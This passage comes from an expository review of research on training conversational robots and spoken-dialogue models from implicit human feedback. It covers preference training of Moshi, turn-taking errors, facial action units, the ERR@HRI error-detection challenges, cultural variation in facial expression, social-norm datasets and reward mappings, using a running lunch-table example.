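Wu and colleagues trained Moshi with a version of direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy from the pairs themselves. For a context $x$, a better reply $y_w$ and a worse reply $y_l$, training reduces

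$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $|y|$ is the length of a reply. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss falls when the better reply's probability rises more, relative to its starting value, than the worse reply's.

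Moshi generates a text version of its speech alongside the audio, at 12.5 steps per second, and fills the steps between words with blanks. A reply that starts two seconds late begins with about 25 extra blanks, so training on the text alone can change when Moshi speaks as well as what it says. Wu and colleagues used only the text probabilities because including the audio made training unstable and lowered average accuracy on spoken questions from 39.2% to about 35%. Their method therefore cannot directly improve Moshi's tone of voice.

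Average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions rose from 36.1% for the original model to 39.2%, and the average score on two safety tests rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. Much of the improvement came from examples of timing errors. Question accuracy reached 39.4% with only the pairs in which Moshi had stayed silent, compared with 36.7% for the pairs that differed only in content.

Training on the silence pairs also made the model talk for longer, though. The original Moshi produced about 21 words before a pause of 1.6 seconds, and the model trained only on silence pairs produced about 88. Every example in those pairs had favoured speaking over staying quiet. Training on the final mixture of 93,490 pairs, which contained a smaller share of these examples, brought the figure down to 51. Even that could be too much for a robot meant to get Mara and Joel talking to each other.

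Wu and colleagues also had people talk to the original and final models for four hours each, and had annotators rate the transcripts. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the final model was rated more coherent, engaging and relevant. In those of 90 and 120 seconds, it remained more engaging, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance. The training pairs mostly concerned the first bad reply in a conversation, which probably explains why the benefit was clearest early on.

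The conversations came from real users, but the judgments came mostly from a language model reading a transcript. If an exasperated user said "no, I said Tuesday", the data could include the words and a long pause before them, but not the sigh in between or the tone of "Tuesday", because the audio was not kept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that resynthesis loses subtle prosody. Keeping the recordings would preserve it, but would also mean storing the voices of people who were just chatting.

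### Rewards for sound, and conversations that never happened

Later work also rewards how the agent sounds. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* combines rewards for meaning, audio quality and emotional consistency. *WavAlign* (2026) combines preference training with imitation of example speech, which keeps the voice stable. The weight on preference training starts at about 0.1 to 0.2, because the model's early outputs vary too much for reliable rewards, and settles between 0.35 and 0.55. These rewards score the agent's own speech, so an agent could earn them by sounding warm while Joel grows more irritated.

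Researchers often create turn-taking errors deliberately in order to study them. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) creates conversations in which the system starts talking during a user's natural pause, stops for a backchannel, leaves too long a gap or ignores a real interruption. *NTPP* (2025) tests its dialogue model on 400 scenarios written by GPT-4 and voiced by a speech synthesiser, and finds that the model's decisions about when to speak up or interrupt are closer to human judgments than those of other models.

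Staging an error lets researchers know exactly which error occurred, which is hard to establish in a real recording, but it can also distort the cue. *Spoken DialogSum* places its interruptions 1.5 seconds before the end of a turn, about a second earlier than the CANDOR average, to make the overlap easier to notice. A detector trained on such data might miss the shorter overlaps in ordinary conversation. The data also contain no genuine reactions to the interruptions, because nobody was actually interrupted.

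Most of these systems also assume one user. Moshi has a single input stream for the user's audio, so if Mara and Joel laughed together, it would contain both laughs. The drugstore researchers avoided this problem by having people label the speaker of every utterance by hand, but a robot cannot rely on that during a conversation. *Still Between Us?* (2026) trains a voice assistant to decide whether an interruption by a third person calls for a response. When 100 people each judged four scenarios, they approved of about 66% of the trained model's responses and about 65% of the reference responses, which the researchers had treated as correct. People therefore often disagreed with the reference even after the software had told the voices apart.

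## Sparse facial signals

Suppose a person raises an eyebrow for about a second after a robot asks a question. In a twenty-minute conversation recorded at 30 frames per second, the raised eyebrow appears in about 30 of 36,000 frames. The robot's software has to find those frames, identify which part of the face moved, and decide whether the movement was related to the question.

### From video to action units

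Researchers describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides an expression into numbered action units, each a movement of particular facial muscles. Units 1 and 2 raise the inner and outer parts of the eyebrow, unit 4 lowers the brow, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A coder records a frown as unit 4 and notes its intensity.

Software usually starts by finding the face and locating landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) analyses reactions to a medical robot using MediaPipe, a Google toolkit that locates 468 landmarks. The distances between landmarks change when a facial muscle moves, but also when the person moves toward or away from the camera. Dividing by the distance between the eyes corrects for this second change. Suppose the gap between Mara's eye and eyebrow is 22 pixels and her eyes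 are 60 pixels apart, a ratio of 0.37. If she raises her eyebrow, the gap grows to 28 pixels and the ratio to 0.47. If she leans in and her face becomes 20% larger in the image, the ratio stays at 0.37.

Rotation is harder to correct for. If Mara tips her head forward by 30 degrees, vertical distances in the image shrink by roughly 13%, which would hide more than half of the change from the raised eyebrow. The software therefore also estimates the head's pose, which is its position and its rotation around three axes. A trained model then estimates the action units from the landmarks, the image or both. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used OpenFace, a toolkit that produces 43 numbers per frame: the presence of 18 action units, the intensity of 17, the head pose, and how well the tracking worked.

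Gaze combines head pose with the direction of the eyes. If Mara turns her head 20 degrees away from the robot towards Joel and her eyes 15 degrees back towards it, she is looking 5 degrees to one side of the robot, or about 9 centimetres at a distance of one metre. Gaze can help with attribution, since a frown at a phone probably has little to do with the robot.

All of this requires a clear view of the face. When Li and colleagues analysed their videos of museum visitors, they discarded data from 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, chewing gum and talking. Losing data when people talk would be a problem at Mara and Joel's table, because the robot is there to get them to talk.

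### Smiling at a failure

Even a perfect measurement of action unit 12 does not show whether a person is pleased, because people also smile in frustration, such as when a machine fails repeatedly. If the robot counts every smile as a reward of +1, a frustrated smile reinforces the mistake that caused it.

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this ambiguity with a coffee-making robot that ran in a university hallway for about three weeks. They recorded 49 people in 39 interactions, during which the robot made 43 errors, such as brewing without a coffee capsule. Only some of the errors were deliberate.

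| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two smiling figures are similar but cover different lengths of time. An initial reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds on average and an interaction more than five minutes, so people probably smiled more per minute around errors. A smile may therefore be reasonable evidence that something has just happened, but not that it went well. One participant also smiled and gave a thumbs-up when the robot succeeded where it had previously failed.

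Grimaces were much more specific, but a robot that waited for one would have missed 79% of the errors. Even surprise can accompany either success or failure. In the study by Batra and colleagues, 41 people used a robotic hospital supply cart that appeared to be autonomous. An operator who stood next to the cart and seemed only to supervise it was actually controlling it, and made it fail in most trials. Participants associated surprise with the successful trials, perhaps because success had become unusual. After failures they mostly reported confusion, annoyance and frustration. As failures accumulated, confusion declined and frustration rose, so the same mistake may produce a different expression when repeated. Expressions also vary between cultures.

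A model could narrow down what a smile means from its timing, the movements around the eyes and the robot's last action. To learn this, it needs examples in which somebody knows what the person thought.

### Predicting keypresses from faces

Li and colleagues collected such examples at a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes pressing approval and disapproval keys, as in TAMER, to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. A camera on the screen filmed their faces. The researchers kept 498 of the 561 participants, excluding those who, for instance, had misunderstood the instructions. Only the keypresses trained the agent, but the researchers told some participants that happy and sad expressions would count too. Some also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of friends or relatives in the room.

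The researchers cut a two-second clip centered on each keypress and trained a neural network to predict from the clip whether the person had pressed approve or disapprove. They trained it on about 207,000 keypresses and always tested it on people who were not in the training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Told that expressions would count | Saw a leaderboard | Accuracy |
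|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |

People who knew that their expressions would count moved their faces more, particularly around the mouth. Their smiles were therefore partly explicit feedback, much like key presses. The 66% figure is the closest estimate of what a robot could expect from people who are not performing for it. The leaderboard apparently made people more expressive even though they weren't told to be, which suggests that having a stake in the outcome matters.

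Accuracy of 66% is less useful than it may sound. If a model is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are random, a keypress worth +1 becomes a prediction worth, on average,

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The accuracy minus the error rate is 0.32 at 66% accuracy and 0.56 at 78%, so the agent needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded games and trained new agents on the predicted feedback instead of the keypresses. In the first three conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they scored around 10, compared with around 20 for agents that received the true approvals and disapprovals.

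Learning from faces alone is therefore possible, at least in a replay. It would be harder live, because the keypresses marked when feedback occurred, and the network only had to classify it as positive or negative. Nobody at Mara and Joel's table presses a key to mark the two seconds that matter, so the network would also have to detect whether a face contained any feedback.

### The ERR@HRI challenges

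A simpler task is to detect only that something has gone wrong. In ERR@HRI, an annual competition that began in 2024, researchers build models to detect a robot's errors from recordings of people's reactions.

For the first edition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) released features of the face, voice and posture from 23 employees who had talked to a robotic well-being coach. Two annotators had marked when the robot made a mistake and when the person seemed awkward. Mistakes took up only 17% of the test recordings, so a model could score high accuracy without detecting any of them. One challenge entry, described in *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* (Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, 2024), almost always predicted "no mistake" and reached 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for the organisers' baseline.

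Macro F1 penalises this. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them, and macro F1 is the average over the two classes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{error}} + F_1^{\text{no error}}}{2}$$

A model that always predicts "no mistake" would get an F1 of about 0.91 for that class and 0 for mistakes, so its macro F1 would be 0.45. The model with 82% accuracy scored 0.46, and the baseline scored 0.54.

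The 2025 edition used about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both running on large language models. Error-detection models could use the transcript and audio as well as the face. Cao and colleagues' baseline detected 40% of the errors but raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions, or about eight per session. Sessions in the dataset averaged a little over nine minutes, so a robot that apologised at every alarm would apologise needlessly almost once a minute.

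*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition, which used webcam video of people watching clips. In the Bystander Affect Detection dataset, 45 participants watched 46 videos, 40 showing a robot or a human failing and 6 in which nothing went wrong. A model had to tell from the viewer's face which kind of video was playing. In the Bad Idea dataset, 29 participants watched 30 videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The model had to infer the viewer's prediction from about two seconds of webcam video.

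Both datasets have a participant-independent split, so nobody appears in both the training and test data. The test sets contained 9 and 6 people. The split matters because facial reactions vary a lot from person to person. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, a 2025 study of 26 people, trained separate models on single participants, and the best type of model detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5%. Such a model can learn how one person signals an error, but a robot that has just met Mara has no earlier recordings of her reactions to learn from.

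On the first dataset, the baseline scored a macro F1 of 0.502. Answering "failure" every time would have scored 0.46, since 283 of the 326 test clips showed people watching failures. The published scores for the two classes imply that the baseline recognised only 4 of the 43 clips in which nothing went wrong.

For the second dataset, the organisers used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases a model detects against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold changes. The area equals the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The baseline scored 0.564, so it would correctly rank a random pair of viewers, one who expected a bad ending and one who expected a good ending, about 56% of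 the time.

Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline in at least one track. Parreira and colleagues do not give the teams' scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The baselines were close to guessing, so a model could beat one and still be far from usable.

### People who noticed a mistake and did not show it

A detector can fail because it misses people's facial reactions or because they don't show any. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that helps distinguish these causes. Forty people were filmed as they each had six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought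 the robot had made a mistake. The study used these judgments, rather than the script, to label the robot's mistakes.

This produced 2,600 exchanges, and participants marked 27% of them as mistakes. The software picked out the three moments in each exchange with the most facial movement, and a neural network used them to predict the button press. The best version had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

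The researchers then trained the same kind of network on 139 short clips from an online collection of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral. Its AUC was 0.78, so the method could recognise confusion when the expression was clear.

Finally, they showed 20 of the robot exchanges to 17 people unfamiliar with the study. These raters watched each exchange in full, without sound, and judged whether the robot had made a mistake. On average they were right 56% of the time, and the best rater reached 70%. Since 14 of the 20 videos contained no mistake, someone who answered "no mistake" every time would also have scored 70%. The raters identified half of the miscommunications. Their agreement with one another was −0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

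### What a frown and a blank face are worth

Suppose that one in five of the robot's questions is an error, and that Mara visibly frowns at one error in ten. She also frowns after 5% of all questions for unrelated reasons, such as the sun in her eyes. The probability of a frown after an error is then

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.145$$

and after a good question it is 0.05. Out of 100 questions, 20 are errors and about 3 of those get a frown. Of the 80 good questions, 4 get one. A frown therefore raises the probability of an error from 20% to 42%, and the robot would be wrong more often than right if it treated every frown as an error.

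A blank face is much less informative. It follows about 17 of the 20 errors and 76 of the 80 good questions, so seeing one only lowers the probability of an error from 20% to 18%. A robot that treated a blank face as approval would reward itself for about 17 of its 20 errors.

The value of both signals depends on how often people react:

| Errors that cause a visible frown | Probability of an error after a frown | Probability of an error after a blank face |
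|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 18% |
| 50% | 72% | 11% |
| 98% | 83% | 0.5% |

Frequent unrelated frowns also make a frown weaker evidence of an error. If they follow 20% of questions instead of 5%, a frown in the 10% case raises the probability of an error only to 26%.

Weak evidence can add up if the robot repeats the same kind of question. In the original example, a frown multiplies the odds of an error by 2.9 and a blank face multiplies them by 0.9, so it takes about ten blank faces to cancel one frown. This assumes the reactions are independent, which is doubtful if Mara rarely frowns.

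### Poor models or absent signals

The best evidence that signals can be absent is that human raters, despite a lifetime of seeing faces, did no better than chance at spotting the mistakes in the same silent video. If they had spotted them easily, the fault would have been the network's.

This result may not generalise far. Participants had a button for reporting mistakes, so they may have felt less need to react visibly, as Janssens and colleagues note. The robot never responded to their expressions, and its mistakes had no consequences for them. The sample of twenty videos was also small. A model trained on one person might also do better than human raters, because it could learn a habit that strangers would overlook.

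Visible reactions seem less sparse with the coffee robot, where coders found one after 98% of errors. But the coders knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction to it. People smiled so much throughout that the coders might have found "reactions" to many moments when nothing had gone wrong. People also physically helped the robot after 44% of errors and froze after 14%, and this is stronger evidence because they did neither at other times.

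The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Someone waiting for coffee has a reason to respond when the robot drops the capsule, whereas an irrelevant remark about a recipe is easy to ignore. Being with other people may also matter. Stiber and colleagues found that everyone in a group reacted to errors, while some people who were alone did not. This is encouraging for a robot facing two people, although groups also talked far more about things unrelated to the robot.

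Poor models are clearly part of the problem too. In the second task of the 2025 challenge, models had to detect moments when a user visibly or audibly tried to correct the robot. Human coders had, by definition, noticed every one of these moments, but the baseline model of Cao and colleagues found only 29% of them, possibly because it had only 81 sessions to learn from.

The 2026 results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Labels in the Bystander Affect Detection dataset record what was on the screen, so a clip of a viewer who showed no visible reaction to a failure is still labeled as a failure. A better test would label the error, the person's opinion and any visible reaction separately. Raters could then judge the same clips as the model, first without sound and then with sound and the rest of the conversation. If the extra context helped the raters, it might also help a model.

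The distinction matters because better models and more data can only help with signals that exist. When people notice a mistake but show no reaction, the robot has to change the interaction to find out. Janssens and colleagues suggest that designers elicit feedback where they need it. For example, the robot could occasionally ask Mara and Joel whether they would like a different question.

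## Context, culture and social norms

A camera can measure Mara's raised eyebrow correctly and the robot can still misread it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, describe how the meaning of a quick eyebrow raise varies by culture. Samoans may use it to mean "yes". In the US and Europe, friends greet each other with it but strangers do not, and in Japan it is an impolite greeting between adults.

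Context can also help when there is no reaction to interpret. If people in this office never discuss salaries at lunch, the robot has a reason to avoid the subject, even if Mara and Joel would show no discomfort.

### How much a face indicates

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people experiencing one of these emotions made the expected facial expression 19% of the time on average. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32. Both figures are above chance, but a robot that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. The robot also could not estimate how likely a scowling person is to be angry, because most of the studies did not report how often people scowl for other reasons.

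The review's example of winning judo fighters shows one such reason. Many people regard a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Joel's smile may similarly be meant for Mara and have little to do with the robot's question.

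Researchers disagree about whether the measured link between emotions and their predicted facial expressions is strong enough to call reliable. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included, and a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), notes that the association is larger than 76% of the average effects in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

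Both sides can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory of emotion, but it means one variable accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, which is very little for a robot that has to judge a single face.

### Cultural differences in intensity

Facial expressions reveal much more about what people feel when they are averaged over many people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with reports of what they felt. They trained models to predict the average feeling each video evoked. Predictions from one viewer's face correlated with the reports at 0.26 in the US and 0.14 in Japan, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for predictions from the estimated average face of many viewers. The robot at the table has only two faces to work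 with. Ordinary faces are also probably less informative than those in the study, because participants had been told to use their faces expressively.

Cowen and colleagues also tested whether a model transfers between countries. A model trained on American faces had a correlation of only 0.01 when applied to Japanese ones. When they corrected for each country's average and standard deviation, as software can for each person's pitch, the correlation rose to 0.67. Without the correction, the American model could rate a smile of ordinary strength in Japan as unusually weak.

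The improvement is good evidence that much of the difference between the two countries is in how strongly people show an emotion. It is weaker evidence about Japan as a whole, since only 61 participants were Japanese. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, also work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-related AI.

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated photographed expressions and rated their meaning. Of 28 dimensions of facial expression, 21 showed strong evidence of universality. The study measured what faces convey to others, which may differ from what the person feels. For example, people everywhere could agree that Joel looks amused when he is only being polite.

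Cultures seem to differ more in politeness than in spontaneous facial expression. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles and found that spontaneous expressions were largely similar across cultures, while their intensity and the tendency to mask them varied. In one experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful videos. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. A robot that treated smiles as a sign of enjoyment would have wrongly inferred that the Japanese students enjoyed the videos more when the experimenter was present.

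People take a moment to start masking their reactions. At the 2004 Olympics, athletes from different cultures at first reacted similarly to winning or losing, and cultural differences appeared within the next few seconds. A robot might therefore do better to rely on the first second of a reaction than on the next five, although a question over lunch will rarely provoke such a strong reaction. The review also has a limitation that Gallant and colleagues describe in the wider literature, where studies often use nationality as a stand-in for culture and so hide the differences within a country.

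### One averted gaze under two norms

Suppose a manager stops at the table and Joel looks away while she talks. This suggests discomfort in workplaces where people look at whoever is speaking, but in others a junior employee lowers his eyes out of respect. Gallant and colleagues list averted gaze and a lowered head among the more inhibited displays common in collectivist cultures.

The robot can apply Bayes' rule here as it would to a trainer's silence. Suppose the probability that Joel is uncomfortable is 30% before he looks away. With illustrative values for how often he looks away, the results are:

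| Norm | Looks away when uncomfortable | Looks away when comfortable | Probability of discomfort after he looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the speaker | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Lower your eyes before a senior | 40% | 80% | 18% |
| Either, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The same glance nearly doubles the probability of discomfort under the first norm and cuts it by more than a third under the second. With these numbers, if the robot has no information about which norm applies, the glance leaves the probability at 30%. If the robot were 90% sure of the second norm, the probability would be 20%, close to what it would be if the robot were certain.

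### What has just happened, and what happened before

The robot's last action is part of the context too. In *Context2*, Candon and Vázquez describe a robot in a kitchen. A person who smiles just after the robot hands them a spoon may be pleased with the help, but the same smile may show that the person feels awkward if the robot has only been watching.

An online study tested the value of context by having 194 people play Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner that helped either early or late in the game. Models predicted which kind of help each person preferred, starting from survey answers. For each of the four types of model, the best version also used facial and body movements plus at least one other source of context, such as game logs or demographics. Using every source was not always best, so adding context can also make predictions worse.

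Reactions may also fade as an interaction goes on. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets that cover whole interactions and include people's explicit evaluations of the robot. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot. In games 3 and 4 the robot crossed to the player's side three times to help, and in games 5 and 6 it did so once. The researchers summed players' facial action units as a rough measure of expressiveness, which was higher during the visits in games 3 and 4.

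That comparison is not entirely fair, because the single visits came only at the end of the game, when the robot had finished its own work. But the first visit of game 3 also drew more expression than the third visit of game 4, when the robot was following the same strategy.

In the second dataset, a tabletop robot called Shutter photographed 40 people six times each. Before each photograph, it performed four actions, such as telling a joke or turning its face away. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, although they became more expressive within each set of four. The downward trend was statistically significant but explained little of the variation.

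Even a modest decline could mislead an agent that learns from raw expressiveness. In an exaggerated example, a joke draws a reaction of 10 at first, and reactions shrink by 3% with every action. By the 24th action, an equally good joke would draw about 5, and the agent would rate it half as good. The agent could avoid this error by comparing each reaction with what is normal at that point in an interaction.

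It is not clear how general the decline is. The Japanese participants in the study by Cowen and colleagues each reacted to 274 videos on average, and their expressions did not become less intense. However, they were instructed to be expressive, and the study involved no robot whose novelty could wear off.

### Learning from norms when nobody reacts

Mathur and colleagues include a community's norms among the implicit signals that could supervise an agent. They note that norms depend on the setting, giving silence in a library and yelling at a hockey match as examples. They do not specify how the training would work, but one option is to collect people's judgments in advance.

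*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 155,000 situational norms. Each entry combines a behaviour with a setting such as a restaurant, the roles of the people there, attributes such as their age, and other conditions such as the country. A label records how acceptable the behaviour is under those conditions. A language model trained on these entries learns to predict the label for unseen combinations, and the researchers found that models could reliably help to extend the collection.

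A small change in conditions can reverse a judgment about whether a behaviour is appropriate. Asking Joel what he disliked about his first week may be fine over lunch but a bad idea once his manager joins them. In training, an agent could score an expected behaviour as 1, an acceptable one as 0 and an inappropriate one as −1. If a model gives these labels probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the question when the manager is present, the question's expected score is −0.5, and the agent can learn to avoid it without ever observing Joel's discomfort.

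In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) asked people directly how appropriate a robot's actions would be. Their dataset, MANNERS-DB, contains these ratings for simulated living-room scenes in which a robot might vacuum, carry food or start a conversation. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the ratings from facts about the scene, such as how many people were present and how close they were. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and one type of network also estimated its own uncertainty, which could help a robot decide when to ask first. However, people rated pictures, and they may object less to a robot vacuuming in a picture than to one vacuuming near them while they watch a film.

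An agent can also learn a norm by watching what happens to others. If Mara makes a joke about a client and a colleague tells her off, the robot can learn that such jokes are unwelcome without making one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of learning in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. Their agents played games in which they could punish one another and see every punishment. Each agent trained a classifier on these events to predict whether the group would approve of a behaviour, and the agent received an internal reward for punishing in line with the group.

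Shared norms emerged among these agents, and under some conditions the norms made the group better off. The method would be hard to use at a table, mainly because punishment in the games was unmistakable and visible to everyone. People in an office more often show disapproval with a pause or a change of subject, so the robot would again have to interpret social signals before it could learn from them.

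Benchmarks test whether a model can recognise the right behaviour in a particular scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,853 videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model must choose what that person should do next and why, with questions on topics such as privacy, politeness and personal space. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while the best models of early 2025 answered about half correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be much smaller. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can pick the appropriate action from a list, which is easier than noticing during a conversation that a norm applies.

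Norms are also a poor substitute for the social goal, because they are more useful for ruling actions out than for choosing among the many acceptable ones that remain. A robot that sits silently between Mara and Joel may break no norm, but it does nothing for their rapport.

### A tutor that lowers its voice

In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) tested whether people value a robot that follows such a norm. Forty adults took a short Japanese lesson from a robot tutor. Partway through, a stranger or acquaintance who was secretly working with the researchers came in and sat about two metres away, apparently busy writing. The robot then criticised the learner's pronunciation and handwriting in scripted remarks unrelated to their actual performance, such as "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that."

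For half the learners, the robot made these remarks aloud. For the other half, it looked around, detected the bystander, turned its body and screen away from them, and showed the remarks silently on the screen. The robot's designers had written this rule in advance, and the bystander never reacted in either condition, so the robot had no reaction to learn from.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Aloud | Adapted to the bystander |
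|---|---|---|
| Robot's awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
| Robot's social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Learner's embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in embarrassment was not. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects. These results do not establish that the adaptation reduces embarrassment, though it may well do so. The researchers also assigned people to the two groups alternately instead of at random.

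The learners' comments suggest why embarrassment might be harder to change. One felt awkward because the bystander could still notice a bad performance, and others found the remarks rude however the robot delivered them. The robot followed the norm of criticising people in private, but its remarks still broke norms of politeness. An agent trained on ratings of its social competence could therefore earn a higher reward for turning its screen away even if the learner still felt insulted.

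### When the norm is the problem

Norms can conflict. If the robot shows Mara a private message while Joel is there, it protects her privacy but may break a norm against whispering in company. Averaging ratings hides such conflicts. If half the raters give the action 5 out of 5 for discretion and the other half give it 1 for rudeness, the average is 3, the same as for an action everyone finds unremarkable. A model that predicts the whole spread of ratings would at least show the disagreement, and the robot could then choose a less divisive action, such as waiting until Joel has left.

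An unjust norm is harder to handle, because learning it accurately makes the robot's behaviour worse. Suppose people in the office rebuke junior staff for interrupting but let managers interrupt freely. An agent built like those of Vinitsky and colleagues would learn this pattern and receive a reward for joining in, because its classifier predicts what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment is fair. Entries in NormBank can include a person's gender, so a model could also learn that people expect different behaviour from women and men. Removing gender from the data would prevent some of this, but the model could still learn the same pattern from roles and would lose distinctions that people consider legitimate.

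Mathur and colleagues propose letting users indicate which norms they want a system to follow. This gives junior staff a say that they would not have if the robot learned norms from a record of who rebukes whom. The proposal does not settle what to do if the manager wants the old norm and everyone else wants a new one. Someone also has to decide which norms the robot may not adopt, however common they are, because this cannot be determined from data about common practice.

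Even a fair norm may not fit a particular person. In the study by Cowen and colleagues, about 70% of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain was specific to the individual, and much less was specific to the culture. If Joel comes from a place where people lower their eyes before a senior but does not do so himself, the robot in the gaze example will put his discomfort at 18% when it should be 56%. The robot can reasonably start with what it knows of his background, as long as it gives this less weight as it learns more about him. Guessing his background from his face or name would add another source of error.

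Finally, a dataset can include people from many cultures and still have labels from only one. In the same study, people in the US rated the emotions in every recording, including the Japanese ones, and further labels came from a neural network trained on the judgments of English speakers in India. To check for one resulting bias, Cowen and colleagues measured physical movement and confirmed that the Japanese participants' faces did move less. That check cannot reveal a meaning that only a Japanese viewer would notice. Rapport datasets have a related weakness, since most come from a single country. For the robot at the table, the most useful labels might come from people who work in that office.

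## Turning reactions into a reward

Even with labels from people in that office, the robot needs a rule that converts a laugh or a frown into a number. A designer can write the rule or have software learn it from examples. The number should reflect how much Mara and Joel value the robot's last action, but the robot cannot observe that value.

### A hidden reward function

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, give this problem a formal definition and call it learning from implicit human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after each action. In their version, the reward function $R^H$ belongs to a person $H$, and the agent never receives its values. It receives only reactions $x$, which occur with probabilities given by an observation function $\Xi$:

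$$x \sim \Xi(x \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, R^H)$$

Here $s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t$ are the situations and actions so far. The agent still has to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards, but these rewards are now hidden, so it has to infer what the person wants from their reactions.

The reactions are noisy and can come before or after the event that caused them. The situations in the formula also include everything else that affects a reaction, such as the sun in Mara's eyes, most of which the robot cannot observe. Cui and colleagues assume that what the person wants stays the same, while their reactions can change with their expectations.

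Reactions cannot always identify the reward function. If Joel's face looks the same when he is slightly bored and when he is seriously offended, the designer cannot distinguish a question worth −1 from one worth −5, however much video there is. The definition also covers only one person, so the designer still has to decide how to combine Mara's hidden reward function with Joel's.

### Fixed rules and learned mappings

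The simplest rule gives +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier system that used a predefined rule of this kind to convert recognised emotions into feedback. Such a rule needs no training data and is easy to inspect. But it works badly if people also smile at mistakes, as they did around the coffee robot that Stiber and colleagues observed.

A reaction mapping is a model that estimates reward from a person's observed reactions. A mapping learned from examples can rely on other movements when smiles do not distinguish successes from mistakes. Learning it requires examples of reactions to events whose value to the person is known.

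### Paying people to care about a taxi

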